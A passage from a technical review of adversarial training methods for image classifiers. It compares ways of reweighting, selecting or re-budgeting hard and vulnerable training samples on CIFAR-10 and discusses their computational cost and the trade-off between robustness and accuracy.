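As the penalty strength $\eta$ increased from 0 to 4, vulnerability became more even on the training set and robust accuracy on the test set rose, but natural accuracy fell. The experiment varies only $\eta$, so it can't separate the benefit of choosing vulnerable samples from the benefit of smoother predictions in general.

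ISEAT, the full method in *Improved Adversarial Training Through Adaptive Instance-wise Loss Smoothing* (Li and Spratling, 2023), penalizes changes in the logits when an attack alters the image and the network's parameters. The penalty is stronger for more vulnerable samples. Li and Spratling report robust accuracies on CIFAR-10 of 59.32% for a WideResNet-34-10 and 61.55% for a WideResNet-28-10 with extra data. They combined ISEAT with recent data augmentation and semi-supervised learning, so it accounts for only part of these results.

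ISEAT and GAIRAT both favor vulnerable samples, but ISEAT's penalty doesn't use the label, while GAIRAT puts more weight on the cross-entropy loss, which does. If the network predicts "dog" for a photograph labeled "cat", ISEAT's penalty helps it keep that prediction under attack, whereas GAIRAT's larger weight would push the prediction toward "cat".

### Training on easy or hard samples alone

Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On the Impact of Hard Adversarial Instances on Overfitting in Adversarial Training*, blame the hard samples themselves. They average each sample's loss under attack over all training epochs, $\bar{\ell}(x)$, and define its difficulty as its rank in the training set:

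$$d(x) = \Pr\big[\bar{\ell}(x) > \bar{\ell}(\tilde{x})\big] + \tfrac{1}{2}\Pr\big[\bar{\ell}(x) = \bar{\ell}(\tilde{x})\big]$$

Here $\tilde{x}$ is a random training sample, so a difficulty of 0.9 means that the sample has a higher average loss than about 90% of the training set. The ranking depends little on the network. Difficulties from a ResNet-18 and a WideResNet-34 differed by 0.04 or less on average, while two unrelated rankings would differ by about 0.33.

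Liu and colleagues then trained ResNet-18 networks on 10,000 CIFAR-10 images, using the easiest, the hardest or a random set, with equal numbers from each class. With PGD training at 8/255, the easiest images produced no robust overfitting, but the random ones did. Networks trained on the hardest images were barely better than guessing on the test set, even after 600 epochs or with other optimizers. Selecting the hardest images still gave a useful classifier when training used no attack or a one-step attack. Late training on random or hard images did more damage as the perturbation limit rose from 2/255 to 6/255.

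Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness*, ran a similar experiment. They measured hardness by how often the network misclassified an image over the course of training, a measure that Liu and colleagues found to correlate at about 0.95 with average loss. These are test accuracies after training on 10,000 CIFAR-10 images:

| Training images | Ordinary training, natural | PGD training, natural | PGD training, robust |
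|---|---|---|---|
| Easiest | 78.46 | 61.63 | 39.56 |
| Hardest | 77.60 | 19.92 | 8.68 |

A network trained adversarially on the hardest images learns almost nothing that carries over to new images, and its robust accuracy is below the 10% expected from guessing. In standard training, however, it learns almost as much from the hardest images as from the easiest.

Training on hard images alone is an extreme case, so Lee and colleagues also removed images from the full training set. Removing the 10,000 hardest raised robust accuracy from 51.80% to 53.36%, while removing the 10,000 easiest lowered it to 49.71%. As they removed more hard images, robust accuracy improved until about 20% of the training set was gone, then declined. But removing the hardest images lowered natural accuracy from 87.19% to 84.70%.

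Liu and colleagues found that adding harder images to the training set improved robustness only if they stopped training early. Hard images may therefore help early in training and do harm later. When they trained on the full set, the network fitted the easy images first. Late in training, the loss fell fastest on the hard images, just as robust error on the test set began to rise. Both changes follow the cut in the learning rate, so their timing is only weak evidence that fitting hard images causes the rise in error, but the removal experiments also suggest that it does.

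### What the theorems establish

Liu and colleagues prove a version of their claim for a linear classifier with two classes, $y = \pm 1$. They assume that the data come from $K$ groups, and that a sample from group $k$ follows

$$x \sim \mathcal{N}(y\,r_k\,\eta,\; I)$$

where $\eta$ is a direction of length 1 that all the groups share. Each group is a pair of round clouds, one per class, whose centers are $2r_k$ apart. A group with a small $r_k$ is hard because its two clouds overlap more. An attacker can move a sample by a straight-line distance of up to $\epsilon$.

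The classifier trains on $n$ samples from a single group $l$. The theorem requires that a linear boundary can separate these samples even under attack, and that the number of dimensions is much larger than $n \log n$. With high probability, the robust error on the whole mixture is then

$$R(r_l, \epsilon) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} p_k\,\Phi\big(r_k\,g(r_l) - \epsilon\big)$$

Here $p_k$ is the share of samples from group $k$, $\Phi(u)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds $u$, and $g(r_l)$ is the cosine of the angle between the classifier's learned direction and the true direction $\eta$.

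The proof shows that adversarial training converges to the direction with the largest margin on the training samples. Because the data has so many dimensions, this is also the direction of the shortest vector that fits every label exactly. That vector has an explicit formula, which mixes the signal $\eta$ with the random noise in the training samples. When $r_l$ is small, noise makes up more of the mixture, so the learned direction is farther from $\eta$. For a new sample from group $k$, the average distance from the boundary is $r_k g(r_l)$, and the attack reduces it by $\epsilon$. The classifier makes an error when random noise exceeds the remaining distance.

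Suppose two groups, with $r = 2$ and $r = 4$, are equally common, and that training on the hard group gives a cosine of 0.6 while training on the easy group gives 0.8. Without an attack, the error on the whole mixture is 6.2% after training on the hard group and 2.8% after training on the easy group. With $\epsilon = 1$, these errors rise to 25.1% and 14.4%, and the gap grows from 3.4 to 10.7 percentage points.

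Liu and colleagues state in a corollary that the gap always grows with $\epsilon$, but their proof requires $r_k g(r_l) > \epsilon$ for every group. The classifier must therefore get more than half of each group right under attack. They derive this condition from the separability of the training samples. That step is doubtful, because a classifier in many dimensions can separate its training samples by fitting their noise and still fail on new ones. In the example, the gap shrinks to 1.6 points at $\epsilon = 5$, where both classifiers get nearly everything wrong.

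The theorem also compares classifiers that are each trained on one group. It doesn't cover adding hard samples to easy ones or giving hard samples more weight, which is what reweighting methods do.

For nonlinear networks, Liu and colleagues prove a lower bound on the Lipschitz constant, the fastest rate at which the output can change as the input changes. When the network has many parameters, the bound grows with

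$$\gamma = \sigma_l^2 + h^2 - C$$

where $C$ is the remaining training error under attack, and $h$ is the least that the output of such a well-fitted network varies within the allowed region around a training sample. The first term, $\sigma_l^2$, is the variance of the label for a given image. Here hard samples are ones with unpredictable labels, not ones from classes that lie close together. To fit conflicting labels on similar images, a network has to change its output sharply over a short distance, and an attacker can use such places.

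A lower bound on steepness doesn't by itself determine robust accuracy. Liu and colleagues also estimated upper bounds on the constant for their ResNet-18 networks at 8/255, and found about 145,000 for the easiest images, 936,000 for random ones and 5.7 million for the hardest. The true values could be much lower, but the ranking of these estimates fits the theory.

### Memorization

A network can fit a sample by learning patterns that other samples share, or by memorizing its label. Lee and colleagues tested for memorization by training one network on all of CIFAR-10 and another on everything except the 5,000 hardest images. The network trained on the hardest images reached up to 100% robust accuracy on them, while the other got 0%. A network did well on the 5,000 easiest images even when they were left out of its training.

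Part of this result follows from how Lee and colleagues chose the images. They selected the ones that networks misclassify most often during training, so a network that has never seen them is likely to get them wrong too. In a more telling experiment, they gave the 5,000 hardest images random labels, and robust accuracy on the test set hardly changed. Doing the same to the 5,000 easiest images lowered robust accuracy throughout training. The correct labels of the hardest images apparently contribute almost nothing to robustness, although randomizing them did lower natural accuracy.

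Dong, Xu and colleagues found that adversarial training can fit even random labels. They traced robust overfitting to the memorization of "one-hot" labels, which give the true class a target probability of 1 and every other class 0. In *Generating Less Certain Adversarial Examples Improves Robust Generalization*, Zhang, Backes and Zhang (2024) suggest that overconfidence on adversarial training inputs is a related cause. They observed that networks whose robustness carries over better to new images are less certain about these inputs.

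If memorizing labels is the problem, softening them should help without removing any images. Lee and colleagues gave the hardest images a target of about 0.9 for the true class and divided the rest among the other classes. Robust accuracy rose about as much as it did when they removed those images, and natural accuracy fell only marginally. Their method, difficulty proportional label smoothing (DPLS), softens each label in proportion to the image's difficulty.

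Liu and colleagues soften each label by mixing 10% of the original label with 90% of a running average of the network's predictions on the image's adversarial counterpart. If an image is labeled "cat" but the running average is 0.2 for "cat" and 0.8 for "dog", the target becomes 0.28 for "cat" and 0.72 for "dog". Easy images keep almost their original labels because the network's predictions are already close to them. In a fast version of adversarial training on a WideResNet-34, these targets raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 44.48% to 51.17%.

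### Giving hard samples less weight

Liu and colleagues also tried the reverse of GAIRAT on the same network, weighting each image by the probability that the network gives the true class on its adversarial counterpart. The horse from the earlier examples, at 0.95, would get 9.5 times the weight of the truck, at 0.10. Accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 44.48% to 46.15%, a much smaller gain than with softer labels. When they fine-tuned an already robust WideResNet-34 for five epochs with 500,000 additional images, the weights raised accuracy from 55.49% to 56.41%. A within-pair term alone raised it to 56.55%, and the two together raised it to 56.99%.

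Zhang, Hong and Zhao lower the weight of atypical samples instead of all hard ones. By atypical they mean samples unlike the main groups in the training data. Their method, MeoW (memorization weights), keeps a codebook of 2,048 prototypes, which are points that move toward the representations the network produces most often. If $d$ is the distance from a sample's representation to the nearest prototype, the weights are

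$$w^- = e^{-d/10} \qquad \text{and} \qquad w^+ = e^{d/10}$$

MeoW multiplies the loss on the natural sample by $w^+$ and the loss on its adversarial counterpart by $w^-$. At a distance of 5, $w^+$ is 1.65 and $w^-$ is 0.61. An atypical image thus still helps the network recognize unaltered images of its kind, but has less influence on robustness training.

| Dataset | Ordinary training, best | Ordinary training, last | With MeoW, best | With MeoW, last |
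|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 52.81 | 45.30 | 55.07 | 54.61 |
| CIFAR-100 | 27.09 | 21.97 | 30.47 | 30.09 |
| SVHN | 54.51 | 45.39 | 59.49 | 57.23 |

MeoW nearly eliminates the fall in robust accuracy late in training on both CIFAR datasets and reduces it from 9.1 points to 2.3 on SVHN. Some of this improvement may come from its loss on natural samples, which ordinary adversarial training lacks. But MeoW also raised the accuracy of TRADES, which already has such a loss, from 53.00% to 55.60% under AutoAttack on a WideResNet.

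Only misclassified samples update the codebook, so the prototypes represent common mistakes. MeoW gives more weight to counterparts that resemble other mistakes than to isolated ones, which is different from favoring easy samples.

Lowering the weight of hard samples can also go too far. Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir (2026), in *Probabilistic Adversarial Training*, aim to raise the chance that a random alteration leaves the prediction correct, rather than to withstand the worst one. Their method, PAT, weights the samples in a mini-batch by

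$$w_i = \frac{e^{-c\,\ell_i}}{\sum_j e^{-c\,\ell_j}}$$

where $\ell_i$ is the loss on the altered image. The theory behind this formula compares several alterations of the same image. To save computation, PAT makes one alteration per image and compares different images instead, which omits a factor that would have been large for vulnerable ones. Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir warn that the weights of hard samples then fall almost to zero, which they call "catastrophic weight collapse". With $c = 1$, an image with a loss of 0.1 gets 134 times the weight of one with a loss of 5. With $c = 10$, the ratio is more than $10^{21}$.

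Their remedy is to replace $c$ with a small number, such as 0.001. The same two images then differ in weight by only half a percent. Weights this similar can hardly protect a network from outliers, though Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir say they do. Adding the weights to PGD training did not consistently raise or lower accuracy under PGD. The changes ranged from −1.4 to +0.9 points across two networks and two datasets.

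PAT does worse than PGD training against worst-case attacks. With a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, PAT raised the chance of withstanding large random alterations from 77.03% to 80.62%, but lowered accuracy under PGD from 45.80% to 32.53%. A version without the weights scored 32.15% under PGD, so the loss comes from the way PAT makes its altered images.

### Three kinds of hard sample

A sample can be hard because it is typical of its class but close to a boundary, because it is atypical, or because its label is wrong. The hardest images in the experiments by Liu and colleagues include unusual, ambiguous and mislabeled ones. Margins can't distinguish these causes. Suppose three photographs are labeled "cat", one for each cause, and after an attack the network gives each a probability of 0.15 for "cat" and 0.75 for "dog". All three have an adversarial margin of −0.60, so MAIL-AT gives each the same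 weight of 0.73 before rescaling.

| Photograph | Kind of hard sample | Likely prediction of a network that never trained on it | Likely effect of extra weight on the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tabby sitting like a dog | Typical, near a boundary | "Cat" before an attack, "dog" after it | A better boundary between common cats and dogs |
| A hairless cat in a costume | Atypical | Wrong even before an attack | Memorization, with some benefit for similar rare images |
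| A dog | Mislabeled | "Dog", with high confidence | Memorization of an error |

The natural margin is probably low or negative for the last two photographs, but it is also low or negative for many typical samples near a boundary, so it helps only a little. The predictions of networks that haven't trained on a sample, or its distance from other samples, provide more information. Even then, a person may have to look at the picture to tell an atypical cat from a mislabeled dog.

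This distinction removes much of the conflict between the two explanations. Average loss over all of training picks out images that are hard for the network to learn, which tend to be atypical or mislabeled. Li and Spratling's measure picks out images whose loss rises most under attack, which can include many typical ones. MeoW's success also fits this distinction, because MeoW favors common mistakes over rare ones.

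The rest of the conflict depends on how a method uses the samples. Liu and colleagues count the within-pair term of TRADES among the techniques that avoid fitting hard labels, because its target is the network's own prediction. ISEAT's penalty has the same property, so it can concentrate on vulnerable samples without memorizing their labels. This may also help explain why weights worked better on the within-pair term than on cross-entropy in the MAIL and VIR experiments. GAIRAT and MAIL-AT, which multiply the cross-entropy loss, still directly conflict with the results on hard samples.

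Atypical and mislabeled images can't fully explain the harm. A network given ordinary training on only the 10,000 hardest images reached 77.60% natural accuracy, so most of the labels must be correct and most of the images must resemble others in their class. Lee and colleagues propose that hard images lack robust features, the patterns that still indicate the class after an attack. Adversarial training can't use the fragile patterns that ordinary training learns from these images, so it can only memorize the images. Some typical samples may therefore stay near a decision boundary no matter how much weight they get.

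In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) distinguish adversarial images that change fragile but predictive patterns from "adversarial bugs", which exploit a weakness of one particular network. To tell the two apart, they run the natural and altered images through four more networks that differ from the attacked one only in their random starting parameters. If the four networks' average prediction changes about as much as it would between natural images of the two classes, the attack has changed predictive patterns. If it hardly changes, the altered image is a bug.

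Weak attacks on an ordinarily trained ResNet-50 mostly produced bugs, and stronger ones mostly changed features. Adversarial training protected the network against bugs at small perturbations, and attacks on CIFAR-10 then needed a limit of about 32/255 to change features substantially. Crawford and colleagues did not test reweighting, but their distinction suggests that the effect of extra training on a vulnerable sample could depend on whether the attack exploits a bug or changes real features. Extra training might remove a bug with little loss of accuracy on unaltered images, but protecting against a change in real features may require the network to stop using patterns that help it classify those images.

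## Changing the attack or selecting samples instead of reweighting

Reweighting methods attack every training image the same way, then change how much each image's loss counts. A vulnerability score can also be used to set how strongly to attack an image, or whether to attack it at all. Attacking only selected images saves computing time, because the attack takes up most of the time in adversarial training.

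### Setting the limit by the sample's own distance

*MMA Training* (Ding, Sharma and colleagues, 2018) argues against using one perturbation limit for every image. Suppose the limit is 8/255 but an image is only 3/255 from the decision boundary. Ordinary adversarial training lowers the loss at a point well inside the wrong class, which can happen even as the boundary moves closer to the image, from 3/255 to 2/255. The paper proves that training with a fixed limit raises a lower bound on an image's distance from the boundary if the limit is below that distance. If the limit is above it, training raises only an upper bound, so the distance may shrink.

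Max-margin adversarial (MMA) training therefore tries to increase the distance directly. It minimizes

$$\sum_{\text{correct}} \max\{0,\; d_{\max} - d(x_i)\} \;+\; \beta \sum_{\text{misclassified}} \ell(x_j)$$

where $d(x)$ is the distance from the boundary and $d_{\max}$ is the distance at which an image no longer needs protection. Images that the network misclassifies before any attack contribute only their natural loss.

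Ding and colleagues show that lowering the loss at the nearest boundary point pushes the boundary away. MMA approximates this point by first running PGD with a limit saved from the image's previous attack. It then uses binary search along the line from the natural image through the PGD result to find where the prediction changes, and saves the distance to that point as the limit for the next attack. For a correctly classified image closer than $d_{\max}$ to the boundary, the final loss is one-third natural loss and two-thirds loss at the boundary point.

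Ding and colleagues measured the straight-line distance of 500 CIFAR-10 training images from the decision boundary. After ordinary adversarial training, 37.8% had a distance below 0.05, compared with 20.4% after MMA. They conclude that ordinary training "gives up" on hard images. But a misclassified image has a distance of zero by definition, so the difference may be due to MMA classifying more of the training images correctly.

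Ding and colleagues tested robustness with 320 PGD attacks per image, most of them made on other networks. MMA training with perturbations capped at 32/255 reached 47.18% accuracy against attacks of size 8/255 and 18.91% against attacks of size 16/255. Ordinary adversarial training at 8/255 reached 46.47% and 12.33%.

The advantage at 8/255 disappears under AutoAttack. *Improving Adversarial Training using Vulnerability-Aware Perturbation Budget* (Fakorede, Atsague and Tian, 2024) tested MMA on a WideResNet-34-10. It scored 57.12% under PGD-20 and 57.59% under CW, but only 44.52% under AutoAttack, where ordinary adversarial training scored 51.92%. The drop from PGD-20 to AutoAttack is about two-thirds as large as GAIRAT's, but unlike GAIRAT's, it doesn't show up under CW. Ding and colleagues had noticed a possible cause in an early version of MMA without the extra natural loss. The loss became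 so flat around each image that PGD had trouble finding the boundary. Adding the natural loss made it steeper, but perhaps not enough.

### Stopping the attack after it succeeds

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Attacks Which Do Not Kill Training Make Adversarial Learning Stronger*, also want to avoid training on points deep inside the wrong class. Such a point may lie among natural images of that class, so the network has to give different labels to similar inputs. They call this "cross-over mixture". In an eight-layer network trained on two CIFAR-10 classes, the internal outputs for the two classes' PGD examples overlapped heavily, but they overlapped much less when PGD stopped as soon as it fooled the network.

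Friendly adversarial training (FAT) checks the prediction before each PGD step. Once the prediction is wrong, the attack takes $\tau$ more steps and stops. With $\tau = 0$, it leaves an already misclassified image unaltered. If the network never misclassifies the image, the attack runs for all $K$ steps, as in ordinary adversarial training.

FAT and GAIRAT, which share the lead author Jingfeng Zhang, both depend on how quickly PGD succeeds, but they use this information in opposite ways. If PGD makes the model misclassify an image at once, GAIRAT gives that image the largest weight, while FAT gives it the weakest attack. For the two-pixel image from earlier, FAT with $\tau = 0$ stops at the third step, where the loss is 0.81, while ordinary PGD continues to a loss of 0.95.

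Zhang, Xu and colleagues found that robust accuracy rose with $\tau$ at first but leveled off after about two extra steps. With a perturbation limit of 8/255, FAT on a WideResNet-32-10 scored 46.13% under PGD-20, close to the 45.80% they cite for ordinary training. Early stopping roughly preserved robustness under PGD, and its main benefit is higher natural accuracy. Doubling the training limit to 16/255 raised FAT's score to 49.86%, whereas the robust accuracy of ordinary training on a ResNet-18 fell sharply once the limit exceeded about 15/255. The reported attacks include CW but not AutoAttack, which came out the same year.

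### Larger budgets for resistant samples

Fakorede, Atsague and Tian set each image's limit, or perturbation budget, from its natural probability margin:

$$\epsilon_i = \epsilon \, e^{\alpha\,\mathrm{PM}(x_i)}$$

For ordinary adversarial training on CIFAR-10, they use $\epsilon = 8/255$ and $\alpha = 0.58$. The budget is then 8/255 for an image on the decision boundary, 14.3/255 for one classified correctly with full confidence, and 4.5/255 for one misclassified with full confidence. A second version replaces the margin with a measure of how far all the class probabilities are from that of the true class. This measure is never negative, so the budget never falls below 8/255.

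The table below compares the budgets for three images, in units of 1/255. MMA uses a cap of 32/255, and FAT uses $\tau = 0$. The first and third images are made up, and the third is 20/255 from the boundary.

| Image | Ordinary training | MMA | FAT | Margin-based budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misclassified, natural margin −0.5 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 6.0 |
| Two-pixel image, natural margin 0.24 | 8 | 4.2 | 6 | 9.2 |
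| Resistant, natural margin 0.95 | 8 | 20 | 8 | 13.9 |

All three methods weaken the attack on misclassified images, but they differ on vulnerable images that the network classifies correctly. MMA and FAT reduce the budget for the two-pixel image because the boundary is closer than 8/255, and they are designed to place the counterpart on the boundary or just past it. The margin-based rule increases the budget for the same image because the natural prediction is correct. It is designed to find counterparts with a high loss, on the assumption that PGD needs more room to do this when an image starts with a low loss.

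Fakorede and colleagues support this assumption with a theorem that, when two images are attacked with the same budget, the loss always increases more for the one with the higher natural loss. This can't hold for every network, because predictions may change slowly around one image and quickly around another. In the earlier examples, the cat starts with a higher loss than the truck, but the attack raises the cat's loss by 0.4 and the truck's by 2.1. The natural margin doesn't reflect this difference, and it sets the truck's budget at 11.3/255 if "automobile" has all the remaining probability.

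The method nonetheless improves accuracy under AutoAttack:

| Training method, CIFAR-10 | PGD-20 | CW | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, ordinary training | 52.72 | 51.80 | 47.95 |
| ResNet-18, margin-based budgets | 56.25 | 53.02 | 49.96 |
| WideResNet-34-10, ordinary training | 56.12 | 54.95 | 51.92 |
| WideResNet-34-10, margin-based budgets | 59.18 | 57.36 | 54.16 |

On the larger network, accuracy also rises by 1.0 point under Square and 2.0 under SPSA, so masked gradients are an unlikely explanation. But the gain may come from the training schedule or from larger budgets overall, rather than from giving images different budgets. The method first trains for 80 epochs at 4/255, then switches to budgets that are above 8/255 for every correctly classified image. Comparing it with a network that has the same first phase but then uses one larger budget for all images would show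 how much varying the budget contributes.

A larger budget may also have little effect on the most resistant images. Li and Spratling (2025) found that many low-vulnerability images were still correctly classified after being moved in the attack direction by about 30 times the usual limit. For these images, an attack at 14/255 is barely harder to resist than one at 8/255 unless PGD finds a different direction.

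### Attacking part of each mini-batch

*Scaling Adversarial Training via Data Selection* attacks only a quarter of each mini-batch. For 128 images, the procedure is:

1. Compute each image's logit margin and its weight, which is largest at the boundary.
2. Divide the weights by their sum to get probabilities, and draw 32 images.
3. Run ten-step PGD on those 32 images.
4. Add the average loss on the 32 counterparts to $\lambda$ times the average natural loss on all 128 images.

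During the first two epochs, the draw is uniformly random because the margins aren't yet reliable.

Since the draw is random, PGD still attacks resistant images occasionally. If half the images have a logit margin of 0.5 and the other half a margin of 5, each image in the first group has about a 44% chance of being selected, and each in the second about 6%. Over 100 epochs, PGD would attack each resistant image about six times.

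The paper tests a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with PGD-40:

| Images attacked | Natural | PGD-40 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 89.27 | 11.55 |
| Random quarter | 71.28 | 30.23 |
| Quarter chosen by margin | 79.32 | 40.25 |
| All | 78.73 | 38.02 |

Choosing by margin beats choosing at random by ten points and also beats attacking every image. However, the baselines are unusual. The ordinary adversarially trained ResNet-18 scores 38% under PGD, while other groups report about 50%. The network that never trains on attacked images scores 11.55%, while such networks normally score close to zero. Attacking only a random quarter of the images should raise natural accuracy compared with attacking all of them, but here it lowers it by seven points. The result therefore needs repeating with well-trained baselines. The paper's setup also lists AutoAttack among its tests, but the results tables don't include it.

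A second selection rule chooses images whose gradients point in the same direction as the mini-batch's average gradient. It scored 32.19%, only two points above random selection.

### Dropping samples that survive three steps

*Hard Adversarial Example Mining for Improving Robust Fairness* (Lin, Ji and colleagues, 2025) uses the attack to select samples. Its method, HAM, runs the first three steps of a ten-step PGD attack on every image. It then drops the images that the network still classifies correctly and runs the remaining seven steps on the rest. The dropped images contribute nothing to that update, not even a natural loss. HAM starts after epoch 50 of 120 and repeats the selection in every mini-batch, so a dropped image can return later.

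HAM then weights each remaining image by

$$w = \sigma\Big(\lambda + \max_j \big\|z(x^{(j+1)}) - z(x^{(j)})\big\|_1\Big)$$

which is larger when a single attack step causes a large change in the logits. The aim is to favor images that even a one-step attack could defeat. If $\lambda = 0$, these weights are all between 0.5 and 1, so dropping images matters much more than weighting the others.

Lin, Ji and colleagues argue that easy and hard images pull the network in conflicting directions. They found an average cosine similarity of −0.11 between the gradients of easy and hard images. This is a slight conflict, since −1 would mean exactly opposite directions.

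HAM, which drops easy images, raised a PreActResNet-18's accuracy under PGD-20 on CIFAR-10 from 43.38% to 51.95%. Dropping the hard images instead gave 47.06%. The HAM paper takes this as support for dropping the easy ones, but even the reversed rule beat ordinary adversarial training by 3.7 points. The baseline probably suffered from robust overfitting, which either kind of dropping may reduce. In the MeoW experiments, robust overfitting lowered the same type of network's accuracy by 7.5 points, so early stopping might provide much of HAM's gain.

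### Counting the passes

A forward pass computes the network's prediction for an image, and a backward pass computes the gradient. Ten-step PGD on 128 images needs 1,280 passes of each kind, and the training update adds 128 of each, for a total of 2,816.

Now suppose PGD attacks only 64 images, chosen by natural margin. Scoring takes 128 forward passes, the attack takes 640 forward and 640 backward passes, and an update on 64 adversarial and 64 natural images takes 128 forward and 128 backward passes. The total is 1,664 passes, or 59% of the original number. Scoring accounts for less than a tenth of this, but it would cancel the reduction if the score came from a full ten-step attack, as GAIRAT's step count and MAIL's adversarial margin do. HAM's three-step test takes more computation than the natural margin but less than a full attack.

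| Procedure for 128 images | Forward passes | Backward passes | Total | Share of full PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten-step PGD on all | 1,408 | 1,408 | 2,816 | 100% |
| Ten-step PGD on half, chosen by natural margin | 896 | 768 | 1,664 | 59% |
| HAM, if it drops half | 960 | 896 | 1,856 | 66% |
| One-step attack on all | 256 | 256 | 512 | 18% |
| One-step attack on half, chosen by natural margin | 320 | 192 | 512 | 18% |

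Training time can fall by less than the number of passes suggests. Attacking a quarter of the images, as in *Scaling Adversarial Training via Data Selection*, should take 960 passes, or 34% of the full number. But measured training time on CIFAR-10 fell by only 22%, from 255.62 to 198.53 minutes, a reduction the paper describes as nearly twofold. HAM cut the time per epoch by 45%, from 142 to 78 seconds.

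FAT also saves time, but on the opposite samples, because it stops early on images that PGD quickly causes the network to misclassify. Its savings shrink during training because it needs more steps on average as the network becomes more robust. HAM's savings should grow, because more images are still classified correctly after the first three steps. Margin-based budgets require at most one extra forward pass per image, about 5% of the full computation. MMA takes more computation than ordinary training because it searches for the boundary in addition to running PGD.

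### Selection in fast adversarial training

Methods that save training time by selecting images for a ten-step attack have to compete with fast adversarial training. Pan and Yao (2026), in *FastAT Benchmark*, trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with more than twenty methods under the same settings. Ten-step PGD with weight averaging took 117 minutes and reached 50.49% accuracy under AutoAttack. LIET, a one-step method, took 43 minutes and reached 49.99%.

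*Vulnerable Data-Aware Adversarial Training* (Feng, Fan and Sun, 2025) applies sample selection to fast adversarial training. Its method, VDAT, computes each sample's vulnerability from its margin, then filters the data so that adversarial training uses fewer samples. In experiments on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and the much larger ImageNet-1K, the paper reports better natural and adversarial accuracy than leading fast methods, with up to 76% greater efficiency.

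The number of passes limits how VDAT could achieve this. With a one-step attack, skipping the attack on half the images in each mini-batch saves only as many passes as scoring all of them uses. If every image stays in the update, VDAT could save at most half the passes, even if scoring took no passes and it skipped every attack. If 76% greater efficiency means 76% less time than a typical one-step method, VDAT must leave most images out of many updates. If it means 1.76 times the speed, training time falls by 43%, which is easier to reach.

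A method's speedup also depends on the baseline. In Pan and Yao's tests, fast methods took between 30 and 94 minutes, so a method could be 68% faster than the slowest without beating the fastest. Their comparison did not include VDAT.

### Faults that selection shares with reweighting

HAM gives dropped images a weight of zero. The ship from the earlier examples, which is misclassified at the sixth step, gets a small weight from GAIRAT but none from HAM. A three-step attack that starts at the natural image and moves 2/255 per step can't go farther than 6/255, so HAM must drop every correctly classified image between 6/255 and 8/255 from the boundary, even though an attacker can push all of them across it. Lin, Ji and colleagues reply that most attacks that succeed do so within the first few steps, but this is true only of PGD attacks, and vulnerability can depend on the attack.

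Repeating the selection doesn't fully solve this problem. GAIRAT also recomputes its weights throughout training, yet its easy images end up close to the boundary, where PGD often fails to reveal their vulnerability. HAM could have the same weakness, and its reported gain under PGD-20 can't rule that out.

Selecting samples by natural margin avoids dependence on a particular attack, but it works only if the margin is a good guide to the sample's distance from the decision boundary. Ngnawé and colleagues prove that a network's logit margin can serve as a score for detecting non-robust samples if and only if the network has margin consistency, a property that links the logit margin to that distance. Most of the networks they tested came close to having this property, but training on samples with small margins may weaken the link.

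Selection can also increase the weight of the chosen images. In the loss used by *Scaling Adversarial Training via Data Selection*, each of the 32 adversarial counterparts contributes 1/32 of the adversarial average instead of 1/128, four times its usual share. This resembles GAIRAT, which concentrates weight on a fifth of the images. But the unselected images keep their natural loss, as they do when MAIL or VIR weights only the within-pair term of TRADES. Weighting only that term worked better under AutoAttack than weighting the whole loss.

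*Advancing Example Exploitation Can Alleviate Critical Challenges in Adversarial Training* (2023) finds that some examples contribute mainly to accuracy and others mainly to robustness. A filter that selects only vulnerable samples could therefore discard images that the network needs to learn to recognize unaltered ones, which may be another reason to keep the natural loss.

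## What emphasis on vulnerable samples costs in accuracy and fairness

Adversarial training lowers a network's accuracy on unaltered images (natural accuracy), and some classes lose much more than others. In *Towards Class-wise Fair Adversarial Training via Anti-Bias Soft Label Distillation*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2025) report that a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 without adversarial examples reached 94.57% natural accuracy overall and 86.30% on its weakest class. With ordinary adversarial training, overall accuracy was 10.5 points lower, at 84.03%, and accuracy on the weakest class was 22.4 points lower, at 63.90%. Emphasis on vulnerable samples can increase or reduce these losses, depending on which samples a method favors and how it uses them.

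### Whether robustness must cost accuracy

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, show that the conflict can come from the data itself. Their model has two classes, $y = \pm 1$, and $d + 1$ features:

$$x_1 = \begin{cases} y & \text{with probability } p \\ -y & \text{with probability } 1-p \end{cases} \qquad x_2, \dots, x_{d+1} \sim \mathcal{N}(\eta y, 1)$$

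The sign of the first feature matches the label $y$ with probability $p$, say 95%, and a small alteration can't change it. Each of the other features is only weakly correlated with the label, but their average predicts it well. With $d = 10{,}000$ and $\eta = 0.03$, the average has a mean of $0.03y$ and a standard deviation of 0.01, so its sign is right 99.9% of the time. An attacker who can shift every feature by $2\eta = 0.06$ can move the mean to $-0.03y$, which makes the sign wrong 99.9% of the time.

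A classifier that uses only the first feature scores 95% with or without an attack. A classifier can do better on natural samples only by giving up robustness. Some inputs have a first feature of +1 but weak features that point to −1. Among natural samples, nearly all of these come from class −1, in the 5% of cases where the first feature is wrong. Under attack, 95% of class +1 looks the same. The classifier can't tell the two apart, so each point of natural accuracy it gains by answering −1 lowers its robust accuracy by 19 points. In general, a classifier with natural accuracy $1 - \delta$ has robust accuracy of at most $\delta p/(1-p)$. With $p = 0.95$, a classifier that is 99% accurate on natural samples can be at most 19% robust, however much data it is trained on.

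Zhang, Xing and colleagues give a simpler example in their paper on TRADES. The inputs are numbers between 0 and 1, and the correct label alternates between strips of width $\epsilon$. A perfect classifier has a natural error of 0%, but its robust error is 100% because an attacker can push any input into a neighboring strip. A classifier that always gives the same answer has a natural error and a robust error of 50%. The attack in this example changes which label is correct, which small alterations to photographs are not supposed to do.

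Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, checked whether real classes lie this close together. The two most similar CIFAR-10 training images from different classes differ by 0.212 in at least one color value, on a scale from 0 to 1. That is about 54 of 255 levels, while the usual attack changes each value by up to 8 levels. In SVHN, with three faulty images removed, the smallest such difference is 0.094, three times the attack limit.

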